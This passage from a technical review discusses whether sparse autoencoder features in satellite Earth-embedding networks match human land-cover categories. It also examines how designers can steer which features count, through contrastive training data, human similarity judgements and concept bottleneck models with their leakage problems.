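BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of squares. Matryoshka does the same but also trains the first fifth of its features to rebuild the embedding on their own. The version with random directions had more features aligned with something (234) than Matryoshka did on AlphaEarth (136).

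The reason is arithmetic. Suppose a feature is active on a share *p* of the squares in a class and never active anywhere else. Its AUROC is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

because it wins whenever the square from the class is active and ties otherwise. To reach 0.65, it must be active on at least 30% of the class. But with 16 of 1,024 features active at a time, the average feature is active on only 1.6% of squares. Most features are therefore too rarely active to match a broad category, whatever they represent. A feature that picked out a quarter of a class perfectly would score 0.625 and count as aligned with nothing.

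The 80% is therefore evidence about sparsity, not about whether AlphaEarth has alien categories. Some features may represent things people recognise but the 14 maps leave out, and others may represent things nobody has named.

#### What training adds

Learning the directions did improve other scores. With 16 active features, the best trained version left only 2.7% of the variance in the AlphaEarth embeddings unexplained, compared with 22% for the version with random directions. The figures for TESSERA were 8.4% and 47%. The trained directions therefore reflect something about how the embeddings are arranged, although we cannot tell what from the alignment counts.

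Benson and colleagues also counted how many of the 159 classes on the maps had at least one matching feature at the 0.65 threshold. The original 64 dimensions of AlphaEarth matched 147 classes, Matryoshka 126, BatchTopK 116 and the version with random directions 110. The last three figures each come from a single training run, so the small difference between BatchTopK and the version with random directions could be chance.

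The original dimensions of TESSERA matched 127 classes. This is striking for a network trained without maps or text, but a match required a score of only 0.65, so a matching dimension may still be a poor detector. Summits and ridges were harder to detect. No original dimension or Matryoshka feature of AlphaEarth reached 0.7 for either, even though AlphaEarth had learned to reconstruct elevation.

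The original dimensions were also better than the sparse features at detecting most of the groups. When Benson and colleagues picked the most specific match for each of 13 groups, the sparse features had an average AUROC of 0.75 on their own group and the original dimensions had 0.84. But each original dimension was typically aligned with eight groups, so the sparse features were more specific.

### Types of vegetation or parts of the world?

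A few sparse features seemed to divide a broad human category into finer ones. Benson and colleagues picked out three Matryoshka features that were mainly active on woody vegetation and examined the 2,000 patches where each was most active:

| Feature | Climate of its top patches | Vegetation that would grow there naturally |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% tropical rainforest | Almost all evergreen broadleaf forest |
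| Second | 39% hot semi-arid, 24% tropical savanna | 69% shrubs |
| Third | 91% subarctic or cool continental | 65% evergreen conifer forest |

AlphaEarth could not have learned about African savanna or the Amazon directly from its American land-cover map. At first sight, therefore, it has discovered three types of vegetation that ecologists also recognise.

However, rainforests, savannas and northern forests are in different parts of the world, so a feature that only marked a region would give a similar table. Benson and colleagues tested this by dividing all the forest patches using up to six features, then comparing the result with 50 random divisions into compact regions of the same sizes. The division based on features did not match maps of biomes or natural vegetation significantly better than the random ones (*p* = 0.31 and 0.14).

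Features with random directions also passed the simpler test. The best of them had 98–99% of their top patches in the expected climates, compared with 93–96% for the best trained features. The three trained features covered more of each climate zone than the random ones and varied within patches, while the random features were active on nearly every square of a patch. This one difference favours training, because it would be expected if the trained features responded partly to the vegetation itself, but Benson and colleagues judged it from maps and did not measure it.

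Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026), in *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, give another reason for doubt. They studied networks whose only input is latitude and longitude, although some were trained with satellite images. Using sparse autoencoders, they found features for rainforest in the Amazon and desert in Australia. One feature covered both farmland and desert in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa, and others responded to faults in satellite images around Greenland. These networks cannot detect the vegetation at a new location, so a feature can appear to represent a type of vegetation when it depends only on the coordinates.

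Field data could determine whether an AlphaEarth feature represents conifer forest or the far north. For example, people have planted conifers in the tropics, and a feature for conifer forest should respond to those plantations, while a feature for the far north should not.

### Features that change when the land changes

Another way to separate a category from a place is to follow a field over time, because its crop changes while its location stays the same. Young and Keshav (2026) used this method in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface* to test features in both networks. Unlike Benson and colleagues, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each region.

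In one area of Iowa, a feature was active on 40% of the squares. According to a US government crop map, 91% of those squares were corn, compared with 45% of the whole area. Farmers there often alternate corn with soy. On land that switched from corn to soy between 2020 and 2021, the share of squares where the corn feature was active fell from 82% to 5%, and the share for a soy feature rose from 5% to 83%. On land that stayed corn, both shares hardly changed. The same corn feature was the best one for corn in 99 of 100 areas across the Corn Belt.

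These features can't just mark a location, because the location was the same in both years. Unlike a sparse feature, an original dimension from the same area has no single meaning, though it is useful to a classifier. Of the 2% of squares with its lowest values, 93% were corn, and of the 2% with its highest values, 68% were built-up land.

Young and Keshav also found a group of features for fire in TESSERA. They used the 2021 Dixie Fire in California to select the 32 features, out of 1,024, that were much more active on burned land than on unburned land the year after the fire, but not before it. The average activity of these features separated burned from unburned squares with an AUROC of 0.91, and it peaked in the year after each of three other Californian fires. When the researchers removed the group from the embeddings, a probe for burned land lost 19 percentage points of accuracy, while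 removing 32 random features made almost no difference.

They then repeated the selection for landslides, logging, storms, new lakes and other changes on six continents, with 3,940 events and crop areas in all. Features chosen using some events gave the expected date for 85% of the remaining disturbances. For logging in Europe, the figure was 83%, compared with 30% for random groups of the same size.

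This is the best evidence that a network trained without labels can form categories close to human ones, but the choice of control limits it. The random groups came from the same trained dictionary, so comparing against them shows that the selection of features mattered, but not that a dictionary with fixed random directions would have done worse. The fire category also required a group of 32 features, which the researchers could assemble only because they already had a map of the fire.

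#### Distinctions that the features did not make

People classify forest loss by its cause. Young and Keshav found that the embedding features for storm damage, bark-beetle damage and logging largely overlapped. Even features selected for only one cause responded equally to the others. All three causes remove the canopy abruptly, so a ten-metre square looks much the same from above after any of them. People tell them apart using information that the embeddings may lack, such as the presence of loggers.

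The features separated wildfires from fires that land managers had set on purpose, but only because managed fires tend to burn less severely. Among fires of similar size in the south-eastern United States, 57% were wildfires. When these fires were ranked by the strength of the features' response and split into tenths, wildfires made up 88–94% of each of the top four tenths. The network had learned a scale of damage that partly matches the human distinction, so it would probably respond to a severe managed fire as it does to a wildfire.

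TESSERA also had features that match human ideas but that few people would think to look for. One was active mainly on south-facing slopes, which made up 91% of the squares where it was active, compared with 55% of the whole area. TESSERA had no elevation data, so it must have learned this from the sensor readings, perhaps because south-facing slopes get more sun.

### How an embedding can contain a category that no feature matches

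Benavides-Martínez and colleagues could use classifiers to identify each kind of land cover from a handful of numbers. Benson and colleagues found that most sparse features matched no category and most original dimensions matched many. An example with two numbers shows how these results can all be true, although they seem to conflict.

| Land | Greenness in spring | Greenness in autumn |
|---|---|---|
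| Winter wheat | High | Low |
| Corn | Low | High |
| Evergreen forest | High | High |
| Bare ground | Low | Low |

Suppose the four kinds of land are equally common. A classifier that uses both numbers identifies all of them perfectly. Spring greenness alone can't identify any of them, because wheat has the same value as forest and corn has the same value as bare ground. It still has an AUROC of 0.83 for each of the four, if a low value can also count as a sign of a kind of land. By Benson and colleagues' measure, it is aligned with all four.

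Suppose a sparse autoencoder has ten features for corn, each active on all the corn in one of ten equally large regions and nowhere else. Together they identify corn perfectly, but each is active on only 10% of the corn, so each has an AUROC of 0.55 and does not count as aligned with any category.

The classifiers in one study show that the embeddings keep the information that separates human categories, while the alignment counts in the other show whether single features match those categories. Neither study shows what mostly determines the distances between embeddings, so neither shows how the network would group the land without labels.

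Benson and colleagues' measurements suggest that location and climate dominate AlphaEarth's embeddings. About 91% of the variance is between patches rather than within them. The values of a typical dimension are still related at places more than 1,000 kilometres apart. The six strongest Matryoshka features account for 40% of the total activity and mainly mark large regions. Rahman and colleagues found that, in the United States, one of the two largest components of the embeddings followed moisture and vegetation, and the other followed temperature.

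Grouping the whole world's AlphaEarth embeddings by distance would therefore probably separate wet regions from dry ones before it separated fields from forests. Within one county, where the climate barely varies, the same method might separate fields from forests first. In TESSERA, a larger share of the variance in a typical dimension (21%) is within patches, so local differences should affect the grouping more.

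This also helps explain why classifiers in different places relied on different dimensions. Rahman and colleagues trained linear probes for several properties, first on all their American data and then on the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 500 locations. The national probes explained between 84% (for rainfall) and 98% (for elevation) of the variation. But the directions found by the local probes had an average cosine similarity with the national ones of only 0.14 for rainfall and 0.36 for elevation, compared with about 0.1 for two random directions in 64 dimensions.

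If there were one direction for "wetter", moving an embedding along it should lead to the embedding of a wetter place. When the researchers moved embeddings one standard deviation along the probes' directions, the target property changed by only 0.007 standard deviations on average. Directions found by another method changed it by 0.073, which is still a small effect.

Some of the disagreement between probes could be noise, since each local probe had 64 weights fitted from 100 examples. Rahman and colleagues also point out that geography, rather than anything odd about the network, may explain it. Rain varies with altitude in one region and with distance from the sea in another, so a local probe can predict rainfall from whichever works in its region. Either way, someone who finds the feature for a category in one region can't assume that it means the same in another.

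### Could designers have predicted these results?

Brown and colleagues chose what AlphaEarth had to rebuild, so they had good reason to expect that it would encode temperature, elevation and broad types of land cover. They could also have expected large regions to dominate, because climate affects every image of a place and several of the targets, including rainfall and air temperature, vary mainly over long distances. A person's identity played a similar role in Lin and colleagues' brain recordings, because it stays constant across that person's recordings, much as climate does across images of one place.

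Young and Keshav tested a more specific prediction. Each embedding summarises a calendar year, so a disturbance should show most clearly in the year of the first growing season after it. Storms Xavier (November 2017) and Friederike (January 2018) struck Europe before the 2018 growing season, and storm Vaia (October 2018) struck after it. The features for storm damage should therefore peak in 2018 for Xavier and Friederike, and in 2019 for Vaia. They did so in all 6 test areas for Xavier, all 23 for Friederike and 41 of 60 for Vaia.

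A person sorting these storms by date would put Friederike with Vaia, because both happened in 2018, but the embeddings group Friederike with Xavier. This grouping differs from an obvious human one, and researchers could work it out from the sensors and the design.

The differences between the two networks were harder to foresee. They learn from mostly the same satellites, but Young and Keshav could detect small fires with quick regrowth only when using TESSERA, while AlphaEarth separated corn from soy better. They suggest that the two training objectives treat time differently. AlphaEarth's reconstruction objective may be part of the reason, since it favours whatever fills many pixels, such as a crop, over a small scar that soon disappears. But this explanation came after the result, and the networks also differ in architecture, inputs and the use of maps and text, which AlphaEarth includes.

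To separate these causes, researchers would have to train the same encoder on the same satellite readings with each objective. They could also train AlphaEarth without the land-cover map or the text and repeat Benson and colleagues' comparison. If its features matched human categories just as well, the categories would probably have come from the sensor data. Brown and colleagues left out the map in one test, but they compared how well the embeddings worked on mapping tasks, not which features they contained.

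## Can designers choose in advance which features will count?

Young and Keshav could only guess afterwards why AlphaEarth separated corn from soy better than TESSERA did. A designer who needed that distinction could have tried to build it into the network. If such attempts worked reliably, designers would have much less need to predict features, because if they know that a network will act only on the difference between corn and soy, they can ignore whatever else it has learned.

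Designers can influence what information a network keeps by choosing its training pairs. They can influence which features dominate the distances between embeddings by training it on people's judgements of similarity. They can also make it base every decision on a list of named concepts, which is meant to determine the features it uses.

### Choosing which examples to contrast

In contrastive training, several features can often separate matching from non-matching pairs equally well. Suppose each picture shows a red and a blue clock hand, each pointing in its own random direction, and the embedding is a point on a circle. An encoder that copies the direction of either hand and ignores the other gives matching pictures the same embedding and spreads the others evenly around the circle. With very many non-matching examples, either encoder reaches the lowest possible loss. *Can contrastive learning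 avoid shortcut solutions?* proves a general version of this result, so feature suppression, where the encoder ignores a feature, can occur even when training minimizes the loss completely.

The researchers also trained 33 networks with different settings on artificial pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. Networks with a lower loss tended to be better at identifying colour but worse at identifying shape and texture.

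They could shift this balance by making the comparisons harder. To do this, they either lowered the temperature τ in the loss, which gives more weight to the non-matching pictures that the network represents as most similar, or selected such pictures more often. Networks trained on easy comparisons encoded colour well and the other two features badly, and hard comparisons reversed this.

A second proof explains the trade-off. If the network only compares red objects with red objects and blue with blue, it does best by spreading the red objects over the whole range of embeddings and the blue objects over the same range. An object's embedding then contains no information about its colour. Holding a feature constant within each comparison therefore pushes the network to learn other features, but also to discard that one.

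The researchers' own method, *implicit feature modification*, makes comparisons harder without holding any chosen feature constant. It subtracts a small amount ε from the similarity of the matching pair, *s*<sup>+</sup>, and adds ε to the similarity of every non-matching pair, *s*<sub>i</sub>:

$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log\frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{(s_i+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

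With ε = 0.1, the gap between matching and non-matching pairs has to be 0.2 wider to give the same loss, so the network gains more from finding additional features. Training on the average of this loss and the ordinary one improved results for colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. On medical images from a study of chronic lung disease, it let a linear model explain 62% of the variation in one measure of lung function, up from 57%. This helps a designer who wants a network to keep more features, but it doesn't let the designer choose which ones.

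### A collection that taught a network to encode emotion

*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026) shows how a designer might pick a feature. Tonmoy added a large amount of speech to the training data of a network that matches sounds with written captions, including about 150,000 clips of single spoken words and 70,000 of people reading aloud. The network's accuracy at identifying which of 35 words someone said rose from 13% to 89%, but its accuracy at identifying a speaker's emotion fell from 35% to 21%.

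The obvious remedy is to add clips whose captions mention emotion. Tonmoy found 29,428 such clips in the network's existing sources and trained the network further on them. In a separate run, Tonmoy used CREMA-D, which has 7,442 clips of 91 actors speaking the same twelve sentences with six emotions. In each run, the network went through the clips about 2.6 times.

| Further training | Clips | Accuracy on words | Accuracy on emotions |
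|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.4% | 21.1% |
| Captions that name emotions | 29,428 | 92.9% | 21.0% |
| Fixed sentences (CREMA-D) | 7,442 | 84.5% | 50.8% |

The larger collection made no difference to emotion, even though every caption named an emotion or a sound such as laughter. According to Tonmoy, this is because the network could find the right caption without the emotion. If a caption mentions a man yelling near some ducks, the ducks are enough to identify the clip. In CREMA-D, many captions contain the same sentence and differ in the emotion, so the network has to encode the tone of voice.

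The CREMA-D result also shows that the network had enough capacity to represent both words and emotions. The test used only the first 1,024 of the 2,048 numbers in each embedding. Using all of them closed only 18% of the gap that the speech data had created, so the speech data had not merely moved information about emotion into the untested half.

Van den Oord and colleagues saw a similar effect without captions when they took all the false continuations from the same speaker.

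#### Can a designer recognise a suitable collection beforehand?

Tonmoy looked for a statistic that would identify such a collection before training. One candidate, the *collision rate*, is the share of clips in a random set of 128 whose exact caption also belongs to another clip in the set. A second measures how similar each caption is to the closest other caption in the set, where 1 means identical.

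| Collection | Collision rate | Similarity to closest caption |
|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 55.6% | 0.971 |
| Captions that name emotions | 3.8% | 0.827 |
| AudioCaps (general sounds) | 0.3% | 0.804 |
| Single spoken words | 0.6% | 0.759 |

CREMA-D stands out on both measures. A check this easy would be very useful, but four collections are too few to show that it works, and Tonmoy measured the separate effect of only two of them on emotion. The statistic also doesn't show which feature the network will learn. Captions that named one of sixteen animals would collide very often and teach the network nothing about emotion. A designer would still have to look at how the captions differ.

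Tonmoy tested the explanation more directly by keeping the audio of the larger collection and changing the comparisons. Grouping clips with similar scenes made the captions in each batch more alike, but emotion accuracy stayed at 22%. Small differences between the captions were probably still enough to tell them apart. Tonmoy then replaced the 25,392 different captions with 16 standard ones, each naming a tone of voice. Averaged over three runs, emotion accuracy rose from 22.1% to 31.0% and word accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.3%.

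This is good evidence that the structure of the collection matters, not just its size. But the 16 captions are effectively labels, as Tonmoy acknowledges, so the designer chose the feature by naming it and removing everything else from the text. The main emotion test also used actors and fixed sentences, much like CREMA-D. This may have inflated the score of 50.8%, which came from a single run. On improvised speech, the new captions raised accuracy only from 20.4% to 22.3%.

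This would be harder with sensors alone. Tonmoy could remove unwanted differences by editing text, but the designer of a camera and radar system would have to remove them from the recordings. That might mean driving down the same street at the same speed and in the same weather, with and without a pedestrian. Tonmoy also expects that mixing such recordings into a large ordinary collection could weaken their effect, because the network could again tell them apart by other features, but nobody has tested this yet.

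### Training on human similarity judgements

Controlled pairs can make a network keep a feature, but they don't determine how much that feature contributes to distances. Designers can specify distances more directly by asking people which things are alike. In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that belongs least. If the pictures show a lizard, a dog and a fern, picking the fern implies that the lizard and the dog are the most similar pair.

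Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used 4.7 million such answers from 12,340 people. They first trained a "teacher" to imitate the answers by applying a linear map to the embeddings of an existing image network. If *S*<sub>ab</sub> is the similarity of pictures *a* and *b* after the mapping, the teacher's probability that *a* and *b* are the closest pair among *a*, *b* and *c* is

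$$q(a,b)=\frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ab}}+e^{S_{ac}}+e^{S_{bc}}}$$

Suppose the similarity is 2 for the lizard and the fern, 1 for the lizard and the dog, and 0 for the dog and the fern. The dog is then the odd one out with a probability of about 67%. If the first two similarities are swapped, the fern is the odd one out with the same probability. Before this training, one of the networks in the study placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed lizards near other animals.

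The linear map raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44% to 62%. Guessing gives 33%, and disagreement between people limits agreement to about 67%. The teacher then judged ten million sets of three new pictures, and the researchers trained other networks to match its judgements.

The researchers tested the results with new answers from 473 people. Some questions compared three very different things, others compared three of the same kind, and the easiest compared two of one kind with one of another. The table shows agreement with the majority answer before and after training. DINOv1 and DINOv2 originally learned from unlabeled images.

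| Network | Very different things | Same kind | Two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 36% → 68% | 46% → 60% | 89% → 94% |
| DINOv1 | 52% → 66% | 63% → 63% | 90% → 94% |
| DINOv2 | 57% → 69% | 58% → 62% | 90% → 93% |
| One person compared with the others | 62% | 66% | 89% |

The networks can score higher than a person because an individual often disagrees with the majority. Much of the gain came from the human answers. When DINOv2 copied the same teacher without the human adjustment, its agreement on very different things fell to 49%.

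The training also helped with ordinary tasks, improving classifiers built on the networks in 32 of 40 cases when they were given one labelled picture per class. But it did not clearly help the networks judge similarity among fruits, among furniture or among vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that the original questions included too few of these items. If so, people's answers set the distances only for the kinds of things they were asked about.

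#### Similar in what respect?

People do not have one fixed set of similarities for a network to copy. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. The dog might seem the odd one out, because the other two pictures show vehicles. But when people saw these next to a picture of a deer, they picked the canoe. Born and colleagues let the context picture *c* change how much each direction in the embedding counts:

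$$s_{ij\mid c}=x_i^{\top}A_c\,x_j$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> and *x*<sub>j</sub> are the adjusted embeddings of two pictures, and a small network computes the matrix *A*<sub>c</sub> from the context. Adding this matrix improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15% and also helped networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already trained on human judgements.

Designers can also tell people which aspect to judge. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) collects separate judgements for each named aspect of a picture. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025), people compared short videos after being told to focus on what the people in them were doing. A different instruction could have produced different distances between the same videos. This method gives designers control, but only over the aspects they think to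 ask about.

People can't judge most sensor data in this way. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026) notes that raw signals from body-worn devices have no intuitive meaning, which makes labelling them costly and indirect. A designer could show people a video recorded at the same time and train the motion-sensor network on their answers, but those answers would cover only what the video shows. For example, people watching the video wouldn't group the recordings by an irregular heartbeat that a worn sensor had picked up.

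### Passing every decision through named concepts

With a *concept bottleneck model*, the designer has less to infer about which features the network uses. One part of the network predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and a second part, often a simple weighted sum, makes the decision from those predictions alone. A car's network might predict "person ahead", "vehicle ahead" and "wet road", and use those predictions to decide whether to brake.

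The design gives each concept a fixed place, which solves the problem Byrnes described of not knowing where in a network a concept will form. It also lets a person correct a mistake. If the network misses a pedestrian, an operator can set "person ahead" to "yes", and the decision should change.

*Hard* bottlenecks pass on only a yes or no for each concept, while *soft* ones pass on a graded score or a longer list of numbers. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared three designs of each type with an ordinary network:

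| Task | Hard bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Objects with labelled parts (Pascal-Part) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| Objects with labelled parts (PartImageNet) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

For birds, the bottleneck barely reduced accuracy, so choosing the features in advance need not reduce accuracy much when people already have a detailed vocabulary for the task. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and many classes share the same parts. Even a classifier that received the *true* value of every concept was only about 12% accurate. Pascal-Part has four concepts per class, but the hard bottlenecks still did much worse than the ordinary network, so having more concepts than classes is not always enough.

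### Leakage through the concept scores

The control failed in the soft bottlenecks that achieved 71–75% accuracy on PartImageNet. The concepts themselves support an accuracy of only about 12%, so most of the rest must come from information that they don't name. This is called *leakage*, which *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible using the true concepts. For the simplest soft design, which scored 71%, leakage is roughly 59 percentage points.

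The exact values of the scores can carry the information. For example, the score for "head" might be 0.93 for one breed of dog and 0.98 for another. Both scores correctly indicate a head, but the final layer can use the difference to tell the breeds apart. The soft designs could therefore predict the PartImageNet concepts with 98–99% accuracy and still leak information.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this to the training objective. It requires the unit *Z*<sub>j</sub> to predict the concept *C*<sub>j</sub>, but doesn't stop the unit from encoding other things about the input *X*. A true bottleneck would also need

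$$I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)=0$$

so that someone who knew the concept could learn nothing more about the input from the unit. Without this condition, an operator who changes the unit may change more than the concept.

Almudévar and colleagues add a term that, for a yes-or-no concept, pulls the unit towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, which leaves less room for other information. But in Alshami and colleagues' tests, the method scored 72% on PartImageNet, so the units must have carried a lot of information beyond the named concepts. On birds, it predicted the concepts with only 72% accuracy, compared with 95–96% for the other designs.

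High accuracy is not good evidence that a model relies on its named concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that even random concepts can preserve the separation between classes if there are enough of them. For instance, 500 random mixtures of an embedding's 500 numbers almost always contain enough information to recover the original numbers. The paper's alternative arranges decisions in a tree and gives each branch only a few concepts.

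*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly. It retrains models after shuffling the concept labels among the images. Because the labels no longer carry information about the images, accuracy well above chance would indicate leakage. The paper also sets every concept to its true value. This improved three models but sharply reduced the accuracy of a fourth, which suggests that the fourth relied on other information in its scores.

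Standard measures of leakage can also miss the problem. They measure how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored almost zero because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer directly from the image.

### Features that nobody named

Hard bottlenecks showed almost no leakage in Alshami and colleagues' tests. They stop unnamed features from reaching the decision through the fine detail of a score, but an unnamed feature can still determine whether the network marks a concept as present. If most pedestrians in the training data wore reflective jackets, the unit the designer named "person ahead" might respond mainly to jackets, a feature the designer did not choose.

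Alshami and colleagues tested the models on artificial pictures of birds in which one attribute had been replaced by another. The models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which is worse than chance, although most had predicted concepts on ordinary pictures with over 95% accuracy. Hard designs did no better than soft ones. The models had probably memorised which attributes go with which species.

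Attribution maps give less clear evidence for the same conclusion. On Pascal-Part, only 5–10% of the attribution for a concept fell on the corresponding part. Many of those parts are small, so even a sensible map would score badly if it were slightly blurred.

Training on similarity judgements doesn't remove unnamed features either. A linear map like the teacher's usually loses no information, so a later system could still use a feature that people ignored when they judged similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues also penalised large changes to the weights, to preserve the finer structure the networks had already learned.

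Designers don't need to name everything a network might learn, only the features that should count, as long as they block the rest. The bird results show that this can work without much loss of accuracy, at least on familiar pictures. But if the list of concepts is incomplete, designers have to choose between a hard bottleneck that performs badly and a soft one that lets unnamed features in. An incomplete list is much more likely for radar or motion data, because people have few words for the patterns in the signal. Some newer designs find concepts during training and name them afterwards, so designers interpret the features after training but don't choose them in advance.

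### Does control hold on new data?

A designer can make a network match chosen concepts on familiar data without knowing whether the match will hold on unfamiliar data. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people correct a model's concepts on unusual inputs, such as pictures with added noise. With a plain bottleneck, correcting every concept made the model as accurate on noisy pictures as on clean ones, because the corrected list of concepts is the same for both. With a design that deliberately lets extra information through, accuracy on noisy pictures stayed much lower even after every correction, because the noise had corrupted the extra information, which people could not correct.

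Their solution reduces the extra information when the model is unsure of a concept, multiplying it by 1 − *H*(*p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of the concept and *H* is its uncertainty in bits. At *p* = 0.5 the model drops all of the extra information, and at *p* = 0.99 it keeps about 92%. The researchers report better accuracy on both familiar and unusual inputs. The method depends on the model becoming less certain when conditions change, so it would offer little protection if the model were confidently wrong.

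Results for training on human responses are mixed. Muttenthaler and colleagues' networks also became more accurate, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers. *HumanDec* (Hou, 2026) trained four image-and-text models to predict which of 16 categories people would choose for a picture. Half the versions of these models learned from people's actual choices, including their mistakes, and half from the correct answers. On new types of distortion from the same collection of experiments, learning from people's choices gave better predictions in 31 of 36 comparisons, and the other five were inconclusive. But on a separate experiment with different people and pictures, learning from the correct answers gave better predictions in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the other seven were inconclusive.

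Some of what the models learned from the human data still transferred to the separate experiment. When people there made a mistake, the models trained on human choices predicted the particular mistake 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often. Hou's study tested how people name pictures, not how they judge similarity, but it shows why testing on held-out data from the same source is not enough.

To test convincingly whether designers can choose which features count, researchers would first write down the features that should affect the decision. They would then train several networks with different random starting weights and test them on recordings from new places and, ideally, from different units of the same sensors. The recordings should include unfamiliar combinations, such as a pedestrian without a reflective jacket and a jacket hanging on a fence. Changing a listed feature should change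 the decision as intended, and correcting the concepts by hand should work as well on the new recordings as on the old ones.

Researchers could also test for unlisted features without naming them. They could take pairs of recordings that match on every listed feature but differ in other ways, and check whether the network makes the same decision for both. If its decisions often differed, either unlisted features would be affecting them or the network would be detecting the listed features incorrectly. In both cases, the designer would not have control. The test requires people to label the listed features accurately, and it can only detect the influence of features that vary in the new recordings.
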